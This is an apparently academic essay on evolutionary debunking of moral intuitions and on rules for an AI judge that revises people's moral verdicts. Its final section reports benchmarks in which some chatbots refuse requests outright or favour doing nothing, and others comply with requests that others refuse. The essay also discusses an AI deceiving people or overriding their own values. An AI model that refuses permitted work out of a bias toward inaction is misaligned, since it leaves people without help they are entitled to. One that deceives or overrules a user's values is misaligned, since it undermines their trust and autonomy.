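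Srinivasan objects that Williams uses a harder test for ethics than for science. Williams asks whether liberals could have convinced people with every rival outlook, but he compares a scientific theory only with its close predecessors. Science would fail the harder test, because many people with supernatural outlooks had no reason, by their own lights, to accept it. Some changes in ethics pass the easier test. Srinivasan's example is the move from a liberalism that accepts empire to one that opposes it. People on both sides of that change presumably have reason to think it an improvement.

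If she is right, Williams hasn't shown that ethics is less objective than science. That matters to Kahane's example, because Williams is immune to debunking arguments only if his reasons for rejecting objectivism are sound.

### When a person's own ideals condemn the origin

Kahane is right that the debunking argument, as Greene and Singer use it, assumes objectivism, but other arguments from the origins of moral intuitions need not. He says that on attitude-dependent views, there is no further standard by which our *ultimate* concerns could be mistaken. Helen's intuition about the footbridge may not be one of her ultimate concerns, and if it isn't, it can conflict with them.

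Street argues, against her opponents, that constructivism leaves room for moral error. Suppose a man thinks he may treat people worse because they belong to another group. On the constructivist view, he is mistaken if that judgment would not survive in reflective equilibrium. Evolution may well have inclined him to favor his own group, and Street notes that we can reject such a tendency on the basis of other judgments we hold. His reason to reject the judgment comes from his other values. If he believes everyone deserves a fair hearing, he should drop it whether it came from evolution, his parents or the newspaper.

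For a constructivist, the origin of a moral judgment matters only if the person making the judgment cares about origins. Helen might have a rule against trusting reactions that merely helped her ancestors reproduce. If that rule would survive reflection, a constructivist can agree that the evolutionary explanation of her verdict on the footbridge case counts against it. People more often have such rules about origins they are ashamed of. Someone who despises envy may withdraw a harsh judgment of a colleague on realizing that envy produced it, and she needs no theory of moral truth to do so.

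An intuition's origins can also matter on views that idealize a person's attitudes by asking what they would be if the person were better informed. Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A moral theory built on this idea could count Helen's horror of pushing as discredited if it would fade once she had thought long and clearly about where it came from. Whether it would fade depends on her psychology, and it might not.

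Constructivism also allows errors that are not slips. A man who favors his own group may apply his present standards perfectly, but his judgment is still false if he would give up those standards on reflection. If an AI judge showed him this and he changed his mind, the judge would have revised his values, although a constructivist would say it had corrected a mistake.

### Objectivists who reject the argument

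Objectivists need not accept the debunking argument. *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument* (Bogardus 2016) examines a common version, which holds that moral beliefs are not knowledge because we would have held the same ones even if the moral truths had been different. Bogardus thinks this follows only if every moral judgment relies on something like a gut feeling, which natural selection has shaped. If we can sometimes see directly, by reason, that an act is wrong, the argument doesn't apply to those judgments. He concludes that non-naturalists can avoid the argument, although they are among Street's targets. He thinks it is a bigger problem for naturalists, because such direct insight fits badly with their view of the world.

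This offers Helen a way out, since she could claim to see directly that pushing the man is wrong. But a strong feeling can also seem like direct insight, and she would need some way to tell the two apart. Bogardus points out that unless Greene and Singer also believe in direct insight, their reasoned utilitarian judgments rely on mental states that evolution has shaped, and are as exposed to debunking as hers.

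*Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism* (Pellegrino 2017) offers objectivists a different defense. Most objectivists think that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So if pushing the man is wrong, it could not easily have been right while everything else about it stayed the same. A person who believes it is wrong therefore could not easily have been mistaken. Pellegrino concludes that debunking either casts doubt on a few particular beliefs or amounts to the ordinary skeptical worry that we might be wrong about anything. This defense works only for true beliefs, so it would help Helen if pushing is wrong and Singer if it isn't.

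Philosophers also disagree about whether anti-realists are safe from debunking. Pellegrino reports that most debunkers target non-naturalist realism, while others extend the challenge to naturalists and some anti-realists. *Medusa's Gaze Reflected* (Graber 2012) presents a Darwinian dilemma for anti-realist theories too.

People who accept the global version of the debunking argument still reach different conclusions, and Kahane traces this to their metaethics. Joyce can recommend keeping morality as a fiction because he thinks only moral claims purport to be objective, so the argument doesn't undermine reasons based on what people want. Street avoids the skeptical conclusion by rejecting objectivism. Neither option is open to someone who thinks that every claim about value, including claims about what we have reason to do, is objective by its meaning. Kahane observes that if the argument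 succeeds, such a person can't justifiably believe she has a reason to do anything, including adopting the fiction.

### Repairing a slip can lead away from the truth

Slips seem easier because Helen corrects them by her own standards, but those standards may be bad. A hospital administrator might believe that foreigners should get kidneys only when no citizen needs one. Reading a file in a hurry, he misses that the patient is foreign and judges that she should get the next kidney because her case is the most urgent. When a colleague points out the conflict, he thanks her and changes his verdict. He has passed the endorsement test, so we can be fairly sure that he made a slip.

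A realist who thinks nationality is irrelevant to who should get a kidney will say that the administrator was right by accident and is now wrong. A constructivist will say the same if the administrator's belief about foreigners would not survive reflection on his other values. For a relativist, the answer depends on what the administrator's society thinks. An expressivist can say that the administrator's attitudes are now more consistent, but if she calls the change better or worse, she is expressing her own values. Most expressivists would presumably call it worse.

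Some views don't count Helen's correction about the kidney as a gain in truth. According to the simplest form of subjectivism, she told the truth both on Monday, when she favored one patient, and on Thursday, when she favored the other, because each time she correctly reported her attitude. This is a well-known problem for the view, but subjectivists can avoid it by appealing to a person's settled or informed attitudes. According to error theory, Helen replaced one false verdict with another.

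Realists can still say that repairing slips helps on average if people's standards are good enough. Suppose that the only possible verdicts on a case are "wrong" and "not wrong", and that Helen's standards, correctly applied, give the true verdict in a proportion *p* of cases. A slip gives the opposite verdict. If she is equally likely to slip whether her standards are right or wrong about a case, a proportion 1 − *p* of her slips give the true verdict. Repairing them therefore brings her closer to the truth on average only if *p* is greater than one half, so a realist needs some confidence in her standards before he can endorse the repairs. If her standards are right 80% of the time, repairing ten slips would on average leave her with eight true verdicts instead of two. If they are right 30% of the time, it would leave her with three instead of seven.

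Constructivists have a particular reason to care about conflicts among Helen's judgments, because they recognize no moral truth outside those judgments. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that constructivists must implausibly say that a person whose judgments conflict has no reason to choose any of the options. Helen's trolley verdicts raise a related difficulty. She could make them consistent in three ways, and if all three would be stable for her after reflection, constructivism doesn't identify which verdict was mistaken.

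### A weaker neutrality

So not every metaethical view counts correcting a slip as an improvement, but the corrector's claims can still be neutral between the views. When he shows Helen that her two answers about the kidney are inconsistent, he relies on logic and on facts about what she said. When she changes one, he can add that her verdict now fits a standard she had already stated. None of this is a moral claim, so even an error theorist can accept it. A realist who thinks Helen's standards are terrible can accept it too, and then argue with her about the standards.

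Expressivists must explain what is wrong with holding conflicting verdicts if verdicts don't describe facts. Gibbard answers that moral judgments are like plans, and a person can't carry out a plan both to do something and not to do it. Error theorists must explain how we should go on once we think that all our moral claims are mistaken, which *Ethics Without Errors* calls the "Now What?" problem. Those who want to keep morality as a fiction can welcome the correction of slips, just as a novelist can welcome an editor who notices that a character's eyes have changed color between chapters. Expressivists and these error theorists can both recognize inconsistencies, though they value consistency for different reasons.

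Repairing a slip also meets Williams's condition, if we treat Helen before and after the correction as the two sides. Both before and after, she holds the standard that gives her reason to accept the change. A change from defending slavery to opposing it may not meet the condition, because the person's earlier outlook may contain nothing that favors the change. The weaker neutrality identifies changes that a corrector can make without taking sides, but these don't include some of the most important moral changes.

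### Neutral between which views?

Someone correcting moral judgments may be neutral about the nature of morality without being neutral about what is right and wrong. *What neuroscience can (and cannot) contribute to metaethics* describes two people arguing about abortion. They disagree about whether fetuses have rights and how much a woman's autonomy matters. Then one says that it is all a matter of opinion and that calling something forbidden only expresses disapproval, while the other insists that there are objective moral truths. This second dispute is about metaethics, and a mediator could take a side in one dispute while staying out of the other.

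*Metaethical neutrality* means relying on no claim that any view about the nature of morality rejects. *Normative neutrality* means relying on no claim that any view about what is right or wrong rejects. If an AI judge tells Helen that distance makes no difference to what she owes a child, it isn't normatively neutral, because many people think we owe more to those nearby. But realists, constructivists and expressivists can all accept the judge's claim, so the judge hasn't taken a side between them. It has taken a side against error theorists, as any moral assertion does. The evolutionary argument lacks both kinds of neutrality, since it assumes objectivism and also, as Berker and Vavova pointed out, that the manner of killing doesn't matter.

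Repairing a slip can be neutral in both ways if we consider only what the corrector relies on, but the resulting verdict won't be neutral. If Helen really believes that one should always minimize deaths, and she decides that she should push the man after being shown the conflict, a Kantian will think she has moved from a right answer to a wrong one.

This separation would be less useful if metaethical views were themselves partly moral views. Väyrynen, in *Normative Commitments in Metanormative Theory*, notes that philosophers widely treat metaethics and moral theory as independent, so a consequentialist seems free to hold any view about what moral judgments are. Kahane partly agrees, since an anti-objectivist theory tries to explain the moral thinking we already do and, if it succeeds, should leave our moral beliefs as they are. But his argument about debunking shows that metaethics can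 still affect which beliefs we are justified in keeping.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went much further. He argued that someone who claims to stand outside morality and says there is no truth about abortion is taking a moral position. If abortion is not wrong because nothing is, then it is not wrong, which is what one side of the dispute already believes. Forcehimes (2020), in *On L. W. Sumner’s “Normative ethics and metaethics”*, describes an argument in this tradition against the possibility of metaethics. On this argument, a genuine metaethical theory must be neutral, so if every theory turns out to have moral implications, none is genuine. *Metaethics and the Autonomy of Morality* discusses a similar tension. Some philosophers think that only moral claims can help to justify a basic moral theory, but metaethics, which tries to explain how morality fits into the rest of the world,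 seems to have moral implications.

Other philosophers have tried to show by example that no metaethical view is morally neutral. Consider two claims:

1. It is right to interfere violently when someone is wrongly causing massive suffering.
2. It is wrong to interfere violently when only non-moral properties are at stake.

Anyone who accepts both claims must think that moral properties are at stake when someone wrongly causes massive suffering, since otherwise it would be wrong to interfere. A person who denies that moral properties exist therefore has to reject at least one of the claims, and both look like moral claims. But few people have a view about the second claim before they study metaethics. A defender of neutrality can say that the second claim only looks moral and is really metaethical, but must then explain how to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

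Metaethics can clearly affect how people do ethics, so in practice we needn't settle whether it is always partly moral. In *Unifying Moral Methodology*, McPherson (2012) argues that metaethical theories can help to resolve disputes about method in normative ethics. Whether to discard an intuition because of its origin is such a dispute, and using evolutionary debunking in an AI judge means taking a side in it, even if the judge's designers know nothing about metaethics.

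*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) reports an argument that any AI system giving moral advice must implicitly take a stance on whether moral properties exist independently of minds. The paper also warns that human biases, such as framing effects, cause trouble for either stance, because a realist system may treat them as moral facts and an anti-realist system may preserve them as attitudes. The argument seems right about a system that tells people what they ought to do. Without taking such a stance, a more modest AI judge could show Helen the answers she gave under two wordings, ask which she stands by, and report that her new verdict fits what she said before. If it also called the new verdict more accurate, it would be assuming that there is something for a verdict to be accurate about, and that Helen's standards are a good guide to it.

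## How much an AI judge may change under four rules

Before an AI judge reviews Helen's moral verdicts, someone has to decide which ones it may change. The four rules below are increasingly permissive, each allowing all the changes the previous one allows and some others.

- *Rule A.* The judge settles only verdicts on which the person wavers. It shows Helen that she picked different patients on Monday and Thursday, and records the answer she stands by.
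- *Rule B.* The judge also changes a verdict that breaks a principle the person holds, provided that she accepts the change after seeing the conflict.
- *Rule C.* The judge also drops an intuition if the person accepts the premise that critics use to debunk it, for example that it makes no moral difference whether a killer uses his muscles or a machine.
- *Rule D.* The judge also drops every intuition that critics consider debunked, whether or not the person agrees with them.

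### A thousand verdicts

Suppose someone gives 1,000 moral verdicts. She wavers on 80 of them. Another 50 conflict with a principle she has stated, and when the judge shows her these conflicts, she changes the verdict in 30 cases, the principle in 15 and neither in 5. Another 200 rest on duty-based intuitions that critics reject, and she accepts the critics' premise in 20 of those cases. The other 670 raise none of these problems.

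| Rule | Changes it adds | Number added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verdicts on which she wavers | 80 | 80 |
| B | Verdicts she gives up because they break her principles | 30 | 110 |
| C | Intuitions whose debunking premise she accepts | 20 | 130 |
| D | All the other intuitions that critics reject | 180 | 310 |

Rule D allows 180 more changes than rule C. In those 180 cases the person doesn't waver, breaks none of her own principles and rejects the critics' premise, so nothing she believes justifies the change. To justify it, the judge has to assume a moral claim, such as that the manner of killing doesn't matter, or a metaethical one, such as objectivism, or both. More than half of the changes under rule D depend on such assumptions.

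The gap between rules C and D depends on only two numbers in the example: how many intuitions critics reject, and in how many of those cases the person accepts their premise. If she wavered on 140 verdicts instead of 80, to match the 14% average in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, every total would rise by 60 and the gap would still be 180. If she accepted the critics' premise in half of the 200 cases, the gap would shrink to 100. It would also shrink if the groups overlapped, as they surely would in real life, because rule A would already cover some of the intuitions that critics reject.

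The example also assumes the person makes the choices rules A and B leave to her. A judge that settled her 80 wavering verdicts by its own standard would change more of them than rules B and C together add. A judge that enforced her stated principles without asking her would change all 50 conflicting verdicts, including 15 that conflict with a principle she no longer holds.

The number of verdicts the judge may change under rule D isn't fixed, because critics disagree about which moral beliefs they have debunked. Singer would keep the belief that five deaths are worse than one, while Kahane thinks the same argument undermines it. Joyce's argument applies to all 1,000 verdicts. Someone therefore has to choose which critics the judge will follow. *Meta-ethics and AI* points out that engineers still decide which ethical framework and values their systems should have, even though they often can't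 predict what a system will do in a particular situation. Under rule D, the engineers' choice would settle the 180 verdicts the same way for every user.

Critics also don't always claim as much as the rule assumes. Dale and Gawronski's *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* summarizes Greene's argument as saying that the influence of personal force makes duty-based verdicts on trolley problems "at least somewhat unreliable". If Helen accepted that, she might reasonably lower her confidence that pushing the man is wrong from 90% to 75%, but she would still think it wrong.

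### Five hard cases

The table sorts five disputed kinds of verdict by the first of the four rules under which an AI judge could change them.

| Verdict | First rule that would change it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A harsher sentence because of unnoticed racial bias | B for most people | Whether she thinks that race should not matter |
| Giving nothing to distant strangers is fine | B for some, D for others | Whether she thinks that nearness matters |
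| Harmless incest is wrong | C for some, D for others | Whether she has a reason that doesn't involve birth defects |
| Pushing the man off the bridge is wrong | C for a few, D for most | Whether she objects only to the use of muscles |
| Wrongdoers deserve to suffer | D for most people | Whether she has some more basic standard that condemns it |

**Racial bias.** According to Harvard Magazine's *Death penalty critiqued by Carol and Jordan Steiker* (2016), an article about a book by two legal scholars, many American states have imposed the death penalty in racially discriminatory ways. Rule B applies when race influences a juror who thinks it shouldn't, but the rule is harder to use here than in the kidney case because the bias appears only across many verdicts. Suppose a man reads 400 summaries of murder cases and recommends death for 60 of 200 Black defendants and 30 of 200 white defendants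 whose crimes were similar. He can agree that race influenced him and still not know which recommendations to withdraw. He also has to decide whether he was too harsh to one group or too lenient to the other. An AI judge could remove every indication of race from the summaries and ask him to judge the cases again, so that the new verdicts would be his own.

Suppose instead that he openly believes Black defendants deserve harsher punishment. If he holds the belief firmly and it fits his other principles, rules A to C leave his verdicts alone, but rule D drops them. This is the best argument for rule D. But a judge that checks only whether critics reject an intuition and its owner defends it would treat Helen's refusal to push the man and this man's racism alike. To treat them differently, the judge has to rely on the moral view that the critics are right about race and may be wrong about the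 footbridge. A judge that corrected the racist would have good reason to rely on that view, but it would not be neutral.

**Distant strangers.** If distance is Helen's only reason and she thinks it doesn't matter in itself, rule B applies. If she thinks people owe more to their neighbors, only rule D would change her verdict. Her answer is also weaker because it saves her money, and Rawls set aside judgments from which the person stands to gain. A judge could therefore ask her whether someone else as well off as she is ought to send the money. If she says yes, she has a principle that applies to her too. If she says giving is optional for that person as well, her own savings probably don't explain her verdict.

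**Harmless incest.** Greene's premise is that we should stop condemning the siblings Joe and Jane, who take care not to have children, if our only ground is an inclination that evolved to prevent birth defects. Someone who accepts this and finds that she has no other ground should drop her verdict, so rule C applies. Lott lists other reasons she might have, such as that incest is incompatible with respect for persons, that it erodes boundaries which matter in human life, that it always shows a bad character, or that a rule allowing some of it would do harm in the long run. Greene says that requiring people to have no other reason only stops them from evading the debunking argument. But someone who has one of these reasons isn't evading it, because the premise covers only people whose sole ground is the evolved inclination.

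Haidt's similar story about a brother and sister seemed to show that most people have no such reason. In a study he ran with two colleagues in 2000, 20% of participants at first said that the siblings' act was acceptable, and 32% said so after an interviewer had challenged their reasons. Many of the rest kept condemning the act while admitting they couldn't justify doing so, which Haidt called *moral dumbfounding*. Later research gives a judge reason to doubt that these people should drop their verdict under Greene's premise. According to the online notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman found in 2015 that only 3 of 14 people without supporting reasons disapproved of the siblings. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people who condemn the act usually have some reason.

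Other findings suggest that people may fail to state a reason because of how and when someone asks. Haidt and Bjorklund reported that people became dumbfounded more often while doing a distracting task, although the task didn't change their verdicts. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people had more difficulty justifying their verdict on a harmless but offensive act than on a harmful one. They had significantly less difficulty justifying their judgment of the character of the person who committed the offensive act. Before an AI judge decides that Helen has no reason to condemn Joe and Jane, it should give her time and ask what she thinks of them as people.

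**The footbridge.** Few people waver on this case, and someone who stated the principle of saving the most lives may withdraw it when she sees that it implies pushing the man. Rule C applies if Helen thinks it doesn't matter whether she uses her muscles and would drop the man through a trap door. Even then, the judge can't discard Helen's verdict on pushing for her, since she may prefer to give up her verdict on the trap door. Rule C therefore needs the same condition as rule B, that the person decides which of the conflicting verdicts to give up. If Helen objects to using the man as a means, she can accept the critics' premise that muscles are irrelevant and still refuse both to push him and to drop him through the trap door.

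**Retribution.** Many people think that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, even if punishing them does no good. Roberts (2023), a law review article about responses to homicide, calls this view "undeniably fundamental" to how Americans talk about crime. Cosker-Rowland considers it one of the beliefs most vulnerable to an evolutionary explanation. But people who hold it usually treat it as a basic standard, so their verdicts on particular criminals are consistent with their principles. Only rule D would drop those verdicts, and it would do so for a large part of the public.

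Roberts shows that a critic can change much of what follows from retributive beliefs without debunking them. Roberts starts from the values behind retributive theories and argues that these theories can't fully account for homicide unless they include principles of restorative justice, which aims to repair the damage that a crime has done. On Roberts's argument, a retributive theory that includes these principles can no longer justify the death penalty. A reader who finds this convincing may oppose executions and still believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment. Whether the reader has corrected a slip depends on whether she already accepted Roberts's starting values or came to accept them while reading.

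### When the judge supplies the argument

Rule C is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify when the person has to accept the critics' premise. In the invented example, she accepted it in 20 cases before the judge had argued for anything. Suppose the judge then spends an hour presenting the critics' arguments, and she comes to accept their premise in 70 of the other 180 cases. Rule C now allows 200 changes instead of 130. If the judge persuaded her in every case, rule C would allow all 310 changes, as rule D does, and she would have agreed to each one.

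The judge chooses which arguments Helen hears. If it had told her about Quinn's defense of the doctrine of double effect instead of Greene's case against it, she might have ended up surer that pushing is wrong. Giving her good arguments doesn't wrong her, and people often change their minds for the better by listening to them. But her agreement is thick endorsement, which doesn't identify slips. So rule C is as neutral as rule B only for premises she accepted before the judge argued for them, and the 70 new changes are revisions of her values.

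Asking Helen whether she is better off with her new view doesn't settle the matter, because she now judges by standards that the argument gave her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that methods for teaching AI systems what people want have generally assumed a single objective whose authority doesn't change over time. In Helen's case it does change. Before the argument, she thinks the judge is about to talk her into a mistake, and afterwards she thanks it. If a judge always defers to Helen's latest view, it will count any successful persuasion as an improvement, including persuasion in the opposite direction a week later.

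The judge can limit this problem by asking about the relevant premises before it discusses any cases and keeping a record of the answers. If it argues for a premise, it can also present the best argument against that premise, and report the resulting changes separately from the slips it has corrected. Researchers could also test whether people are responding to the argument or to the judge. Nielsen and Rehbeck used absurd opposite rules for a similar purpose in their lottery experiments. The judge could argue for the critics' premise to one group and for its opposite to another. If both groups were persuaded equally often, their agreement would be poor evidence of what either group valued.

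Each person could also choose which of the four rules the judge follows for her. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to a similar proposal for resolving conflicts between values. Preferences about how to resolve such conflicts are themselves values, so people will disagree about them too. That is a serious problem if everybody must have the same rule, but less serious if the judge can use rule C for Helen and rule A for her neighbor. But Helen's choice of rule can be mistaken in the same ways as her other judgments. If she chooses rule D because she assumes that critics reject only silly prejudices, and then learns that some of them reject her belief that suffering is bad, she will probably want to choose again.

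### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious kind of thick endorsement depends on what a person would accept if she knew far more and had far longer to think. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working this out for all of humanity. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is to take box A but his *volition* is to have box B, and that someone who hands him box A isn't really helping him.

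Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Knowing more repairs mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster also covers thinking more intelligently. Being more the people we wished we were allows for desires we would rather not have. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because people form their views by dealing with one another, and he does not want to know what each of us would think after years alone in a padded cell.

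If the wishes of these improved people diverge, the AI should leave options open. If they conflict, it should consider how strongly, how clearly and how widely people hold them, so a firm preference of 10% of humanity might count against a weak and confused preference of 60%. People would also have a say in which of their desires the procedure considered. Yudkowsky intended the procedure as a starting point, and thought humanity might use it to choose something quite different.

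He measures how far an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. A short-distance extrapolation resembles rule B, where Helen sees a conflict and changes her verdict. A medium-distance one resembles rule C with the judge supplying the arguments, except that the AI predicts how the conversation would end instead of having it.

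In another story, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that can read his mind finds that he is acting out of hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, that he hopes to stop hating people one day, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This looks like rule C because the debunking premise is Fred's own, but Fred would deny that hatred moves him, so an AI judge would have to overrule him about his own mind. Few people would object in this case, but murder is wrong whatever Fred's ideals are. The same reasoning would be more troubling if Helen sincerely said that she objects to using a man as a means and the judge replied that she is merely squeamish.

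Yudkowsky thinks that people should not treat one another this way. Between friends, he says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later restatement of his views, he recalls that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He makes an exception for a very powerful AI, because warning Fred that his wish was dangerous and then granting it anyway would not help him. This reason doesn't apply to an AI judge that only gives opinions. If Helen hears the argument about the footbridge and still disagrees, the judge can leave her verdict alone without acting on it.

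One objection to the proposal is that Helen can't confirm a prediction about what she would think after a thousand years of reflection. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But he notes that if people from 1800 had seen America in 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Present-day people with a veto may likewise block moral progress, but without one, nobody outside the system can tell a good extrapolation from a bad one.

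It is also unclear which future Helen's judgment should be final. In a 2013 essay, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 used four objections that the philosopher David Sobel had raised against the theory that what is good for you is what an ideally informed version of yourself would advise.

- A person's ideal self would change over time, so there would be many such selves, and they might disagree.
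- We may be able to judge some ways of life only by living them, and living one may prevent us from judging another fairly. An ideal adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, forgetting the others until the end. Once she remembered them all, she might no longer see each life as she saw it while living it.
- The experience might also drive her mad.
- She might become so used to perfection that she thought her ordinary self would be better off dead.

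Rosati (1995) describes the ideal behind such theories as a "birds-eye point of view" from which we could survey all our possible lives. Sobel's objections suggest that nobody could take that view and remain a good judge.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that an AI could simulate many versions of Helen, developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade. They argue that such a parliament would escape the first three objections, though perhaps not the fourth. But no member would have lived every life, and if most paths led to madness, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad. The designers would also have to decide who gets a seat and how to count the votes. The order of the cases influenced even the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, so the paths along which the AI developed Helen's views could well affect the vote.

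Muehlhauser and his co-author say that the extrapolation isn't meant to define what is good for Helen, only to help an AI find out with reasonable accuracy. That makes minor errors tolerable, but then there must be something for it to be accurate about. David Enoch uses a watch to explain the problem for attitude-dependent views. We check a watch's batteries because we want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, we would have no reason to check. Likewise, if Helen's attitudes determine what is right for her, it is unclear why we should consult her improved attitudes instead of her actual ones. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, from Enoch's exchange with Sobel on this question, notes that few defenders of such views let all of our actual responses count. One answer is that Helen herself wants to be better informed, which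 justifies improving her in the ways she wants, though perhaps not in every way Yudkowsky lists.

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky defends the proposal on practical grounds by comparing it to writing a chess program. Telling the program to make good moves doesn't help, because it needs a definition of winning that it can compute. Likewise, an AI that sees a man about to drink bleach he thinks is water should have some definite way to work out that he wants water. Yudkowsky suggests separating the man's beliefs from his goals and replacing the beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones. This works well for the bleach and diamond cases but not for the footbridge, because Helen already knows all the facts. Yudkowsky admits that turning people's messy decision-making into coherent advice is not trivial.

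Other critics doubt that people's wishes would converge at all. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal for AI to discover. It criticizes a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and find that they share one extrapolated volition. If this refers to the terrorist programmers in Yudkowsky's essay, it overstates how much the two sides agree. In the essay, he and the terrorists would advise each other to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, but the terrorists still expect everyone to end up accepting Islam. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the two sides would have anything left to fight over. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and aims to help many people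 who pursue different goals.

The result also depends on who sets up the procedure. Yudkowsky concedes that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones. Some worry that a majority would impose its extrapolated wishes on everyone else. He replies that humanity could begin with a collective procedure and later choose to let each person go their own way, but could not do the reverse.

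Finally, *Position* (2026) objects that the proposal is "volitional all the way down". If improved people would approve of some kindly deception, an AI that followed their wishes would deceive us. *Position* proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no wishes could override, arguing that almost any goal requires these things. This restriction would be useful for an AI judge, because a judge allowed to lie to Helen about her own principles could get her to accept almost any correction, and she would have no way of knowing it had lied.

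### Conditional verdicts

An AI judge could also avoid changing contested verdicts by telling Helen what follows from each view she might hold. About the footbridge it could say:

- If you think that only the number of deaths matters, you should push the man, and you should open the trap door too.
- If you think that using someone as a means is worse than killing him as a side effect, you can refuse to push and still throw the switch.
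- If you think that physical contact matters, you can treat pushing as worse than opening the trap door, but you still have to decide whether either is permissible.

In the invented example, a judge that worked this way could comment usefully on all 200 intuitions that critics reject without dropping any. It could also include the critics' premises. Greene's premise about Joe and Jane is already conditional, so the judge can state it and let Helen work out whether she has another reason to condemn them. The judge can also say that if objectivism is true, and if only an off-track process explains her verdict on the footbridge, she has lost her justification for that verdict. It should add that, by the same reasoning, she may have to give up her belief that pain is bad.

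People with very different moral views can accept the same conditional verdict, since it relies only on what follows from what. Differences in metaethics are slightly more of a problem. Expressivists have to explain what someone expresses when she says "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong", because she may not disapprove of lying at all. Peter Geach raised this difficulty in the 1960s, and expressivists have offered various answers. The judge can avoid it by saying only whether Helen's beliefs are consistent, which an error theorist can say too.

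But a list of conditions is never quite neutral, because someone has to decide what goes on it. A person who has never thought about physical contact may start to think it matters when she sees it listed beside the number of deaths. The list also grows quickly. Five yes-or-no questions about which features matter give 32 combinations of answers, and ten give 1,024, so the judge has to ask Helen about some features first and leave others out. If she has no settled answer, a conditional verdict only moves her uncertainty from the case to the principle. That may still help her, since a question about principle can be easier to think about than a case about a man on a bridge, and she can check her answer against other cases.

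Conditional verdicts are of limited use to people who have to act. When a hospital has one kidney for two patients, the AI judge's verdict may be that one has priority if waiting time matters most, and the other if years of life matter most. The doctor still needs a decision. The hospital can choose the standard itself and tell the AI judge to apply it. A patient who objects then knows which standard to challenge and that the hospital chose it.

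Making every verdict conditional would also be a mistake. "If you think that Black patients matter less, the white patient should get the kidney" is logically sound, but an AI judge that offered it would be treating racism as a reasonable option. The judge could instead give conditional verdicts only where it considers the disagreement reasonable, and say plainly that race gives nobody a weaker claim to a kidney. It should present that statement as its own moral claim, because it has not found a slip in the reasoning of the people who would reject it.

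## What current AI systems do with contested intuitions

People already ask chatbots whether they were wrong to end a friendship or break a promise. Nobody has built these systems around the four rules, so researchers have to find out by experiment which way the verdicts lean and how they affect the people who receive them.

### Keeping rules and obeying users

Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench tests leading AI models on 100 ethical dilemmas, many of them set at work. In one, a head of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor tries to enroll a child in a cancer study by bypassing the protocol. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each response by majority vote as leaning towards duties or outcomes.

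According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Anthropic's Claude models from the 4.5 generation onwards gave the most duty-based responses. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would have broken a duty-based principle. It differed most from other companies' models over honesty, refusing a task outright rather than breaking a norm. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most outcome-based model. It carried out requests that others refused and showed little sign of weighing the moral issues.

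"Outcome-based" may be the wrong description of Grok. A model that breaks rules whenever users ask it to would look the same on many of these dilemmas as one that carefully compares outcomes. To tell them apart, the benchmark would need requests where breaking the rule makes things worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 models are similarly hard to classify because they rely heavily on what the user wants and mostly avoid moral language.

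Claude's refusals are ambiguous too. Baron and Goodwin (2020) observe in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that in standard dilemmas, the outcome-based option is to act and the duty-based option is to do nothing. Refusing a request is also a way of doing nothing, so a refusal alone doesn't show whether a model is keeping to a duty or merely tends not to act.

Whoever writes a model's standing instructions can change its leanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most when Brady's instructions favoured duties or outcomes. Across all the models, instructions to reason from duties had a stronger effect than instructions to reason from outcomes. A hospital that deployed an AI judge could therefore change the judge's verdicts on contested cases by adding a paragraph that patients never see.

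The constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude calls for honesty standards "substantially higher" than those typical of human ethics, The Decoder reports. This deliberately departs from common moral norms, but it is a rule for Claude's own conduct. Suppose Helen asks an AI judge whether she may tell her grandmother that she likes a sweater she finds ugly. An AI that never tells such lies itself could still say that this one fits the standards Helen has described. If it condemned her by its own stricter rule, it would be asking her to revise her values.

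### Answering "no" twice

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models are reluctant to act. They gave the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. When costs and benefits conflicted with duty-based rules, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people did.

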